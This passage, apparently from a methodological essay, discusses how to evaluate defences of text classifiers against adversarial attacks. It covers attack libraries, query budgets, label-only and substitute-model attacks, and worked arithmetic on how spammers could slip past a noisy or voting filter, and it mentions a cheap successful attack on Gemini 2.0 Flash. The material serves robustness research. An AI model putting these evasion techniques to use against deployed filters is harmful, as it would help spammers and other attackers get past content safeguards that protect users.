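Many evaluations of text defences cover only a small part of this protocol. Wang and Lin wrote in January 2025 that two widely used libraries, TextAttack and OpenAttack, contained no attacks developed after 2020. Such libraries would not include Charmer, an attack from 2024. They gave this lack of newer attacks as a reason for using established ones in their benchmark.

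An old attack can still be informative, and shared software makes results easier to compare. TextFooler exposed most of the false gains described in earlier sections once researchers rescaled the logits, averaged the copies or withheld its synonyms. Adding newer attacks to a library would help, but researchers would still have to adapt them to each defence.

Wang and Lin also argue for testing on all available test texts instead of a small sample. This reduces sampling error, but it can't correct a score inflated by an obstructed attack.

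Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about ten papers proposed defences for each one that re-evaluated earlier proposals. They also report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the nine image defences as evaluating them. Published code and trained models, ideally from every seed, save much of the rebuilding.

### When raising the attacker's costs helps

A defender might still value a method that leaves errors in place if it makes them expensive to find. Shi and colleagues similarly write of security in general that formal guarantees exist only for small models in simple settings, so most defences work by making attacks harder and more costly. They spent less than $10 to produce a highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

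Athalye and colleagues reject computation time as a measure of robustness. If finding an adversarial example takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, they consider the two equally robust. Carlini and colleagues likewise see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

These objections apply mainly to attackers who have the model and pay only for computing time. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence for a particular spam filter, whose attackers can't see inside it, needs a different kind of evaluation. In that setting, the number of queries can matter a great deal.

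On a service that allows each account 1,000 queries a day, TextFooler, which averages 1,134 queries per IMDb review, would need a little over a day to attack one review. If random noise forced the attacker to send each query 200 times, the same attack would take about 227 days, and the service would have much longer to notice thousands of nearly identical reviews. But an attacker with 100 accounts could finish in just over two days, so the noise's benefit depends on how well the service can limit and monitor accounts.

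The benefit also depends on how often the attacker can use the result. Making 227,000 queries is rarely worthwhile for one fake review, but for a spam message sent to a million people, that number works out to less than a quarter of a query per recipient.

Averaging out noise takes more queries, whereas flat scores may only require a different attack, such as one that uses only the labels. *PivotAttack* reported good results with at most 100 queries per text, although not against a voting defence. The extra queries that TextFooler sends to a classifier with flat scores therefore don't measure how many queries a better-informed attacker would need.

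An attacker who has the model's weights can avoid most of these obstacles. They can average the logits of a voting defence, undo an extreme temperature and sometimes switch off the noise, all without querying the service. Once they find a text that reliably fools their copy, they need to submit it only once.

A good substitute model gives an attacker a similar advantage. Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes for image classifiers using the labels that the target returned. For text, Raina and colleagues used TextFooler to make adversarial examples against an ordinary classifier. Those examples fooled the overconfident DDi-AT model on about 40% of the texts it had originally labelled correctly. At that rate, a spammer with many different messages could expect about two in five to get through without probing the filter.

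A defender who wants credit for making attacks harder should make that claim separately and specifically. For example, the defender could state the accuracy that remains when an attacker knows the method, sees only labels, may change five words and can send 10,000 queries per text. Other researchers could then test the claim with a better label-only attack or a substitute model.
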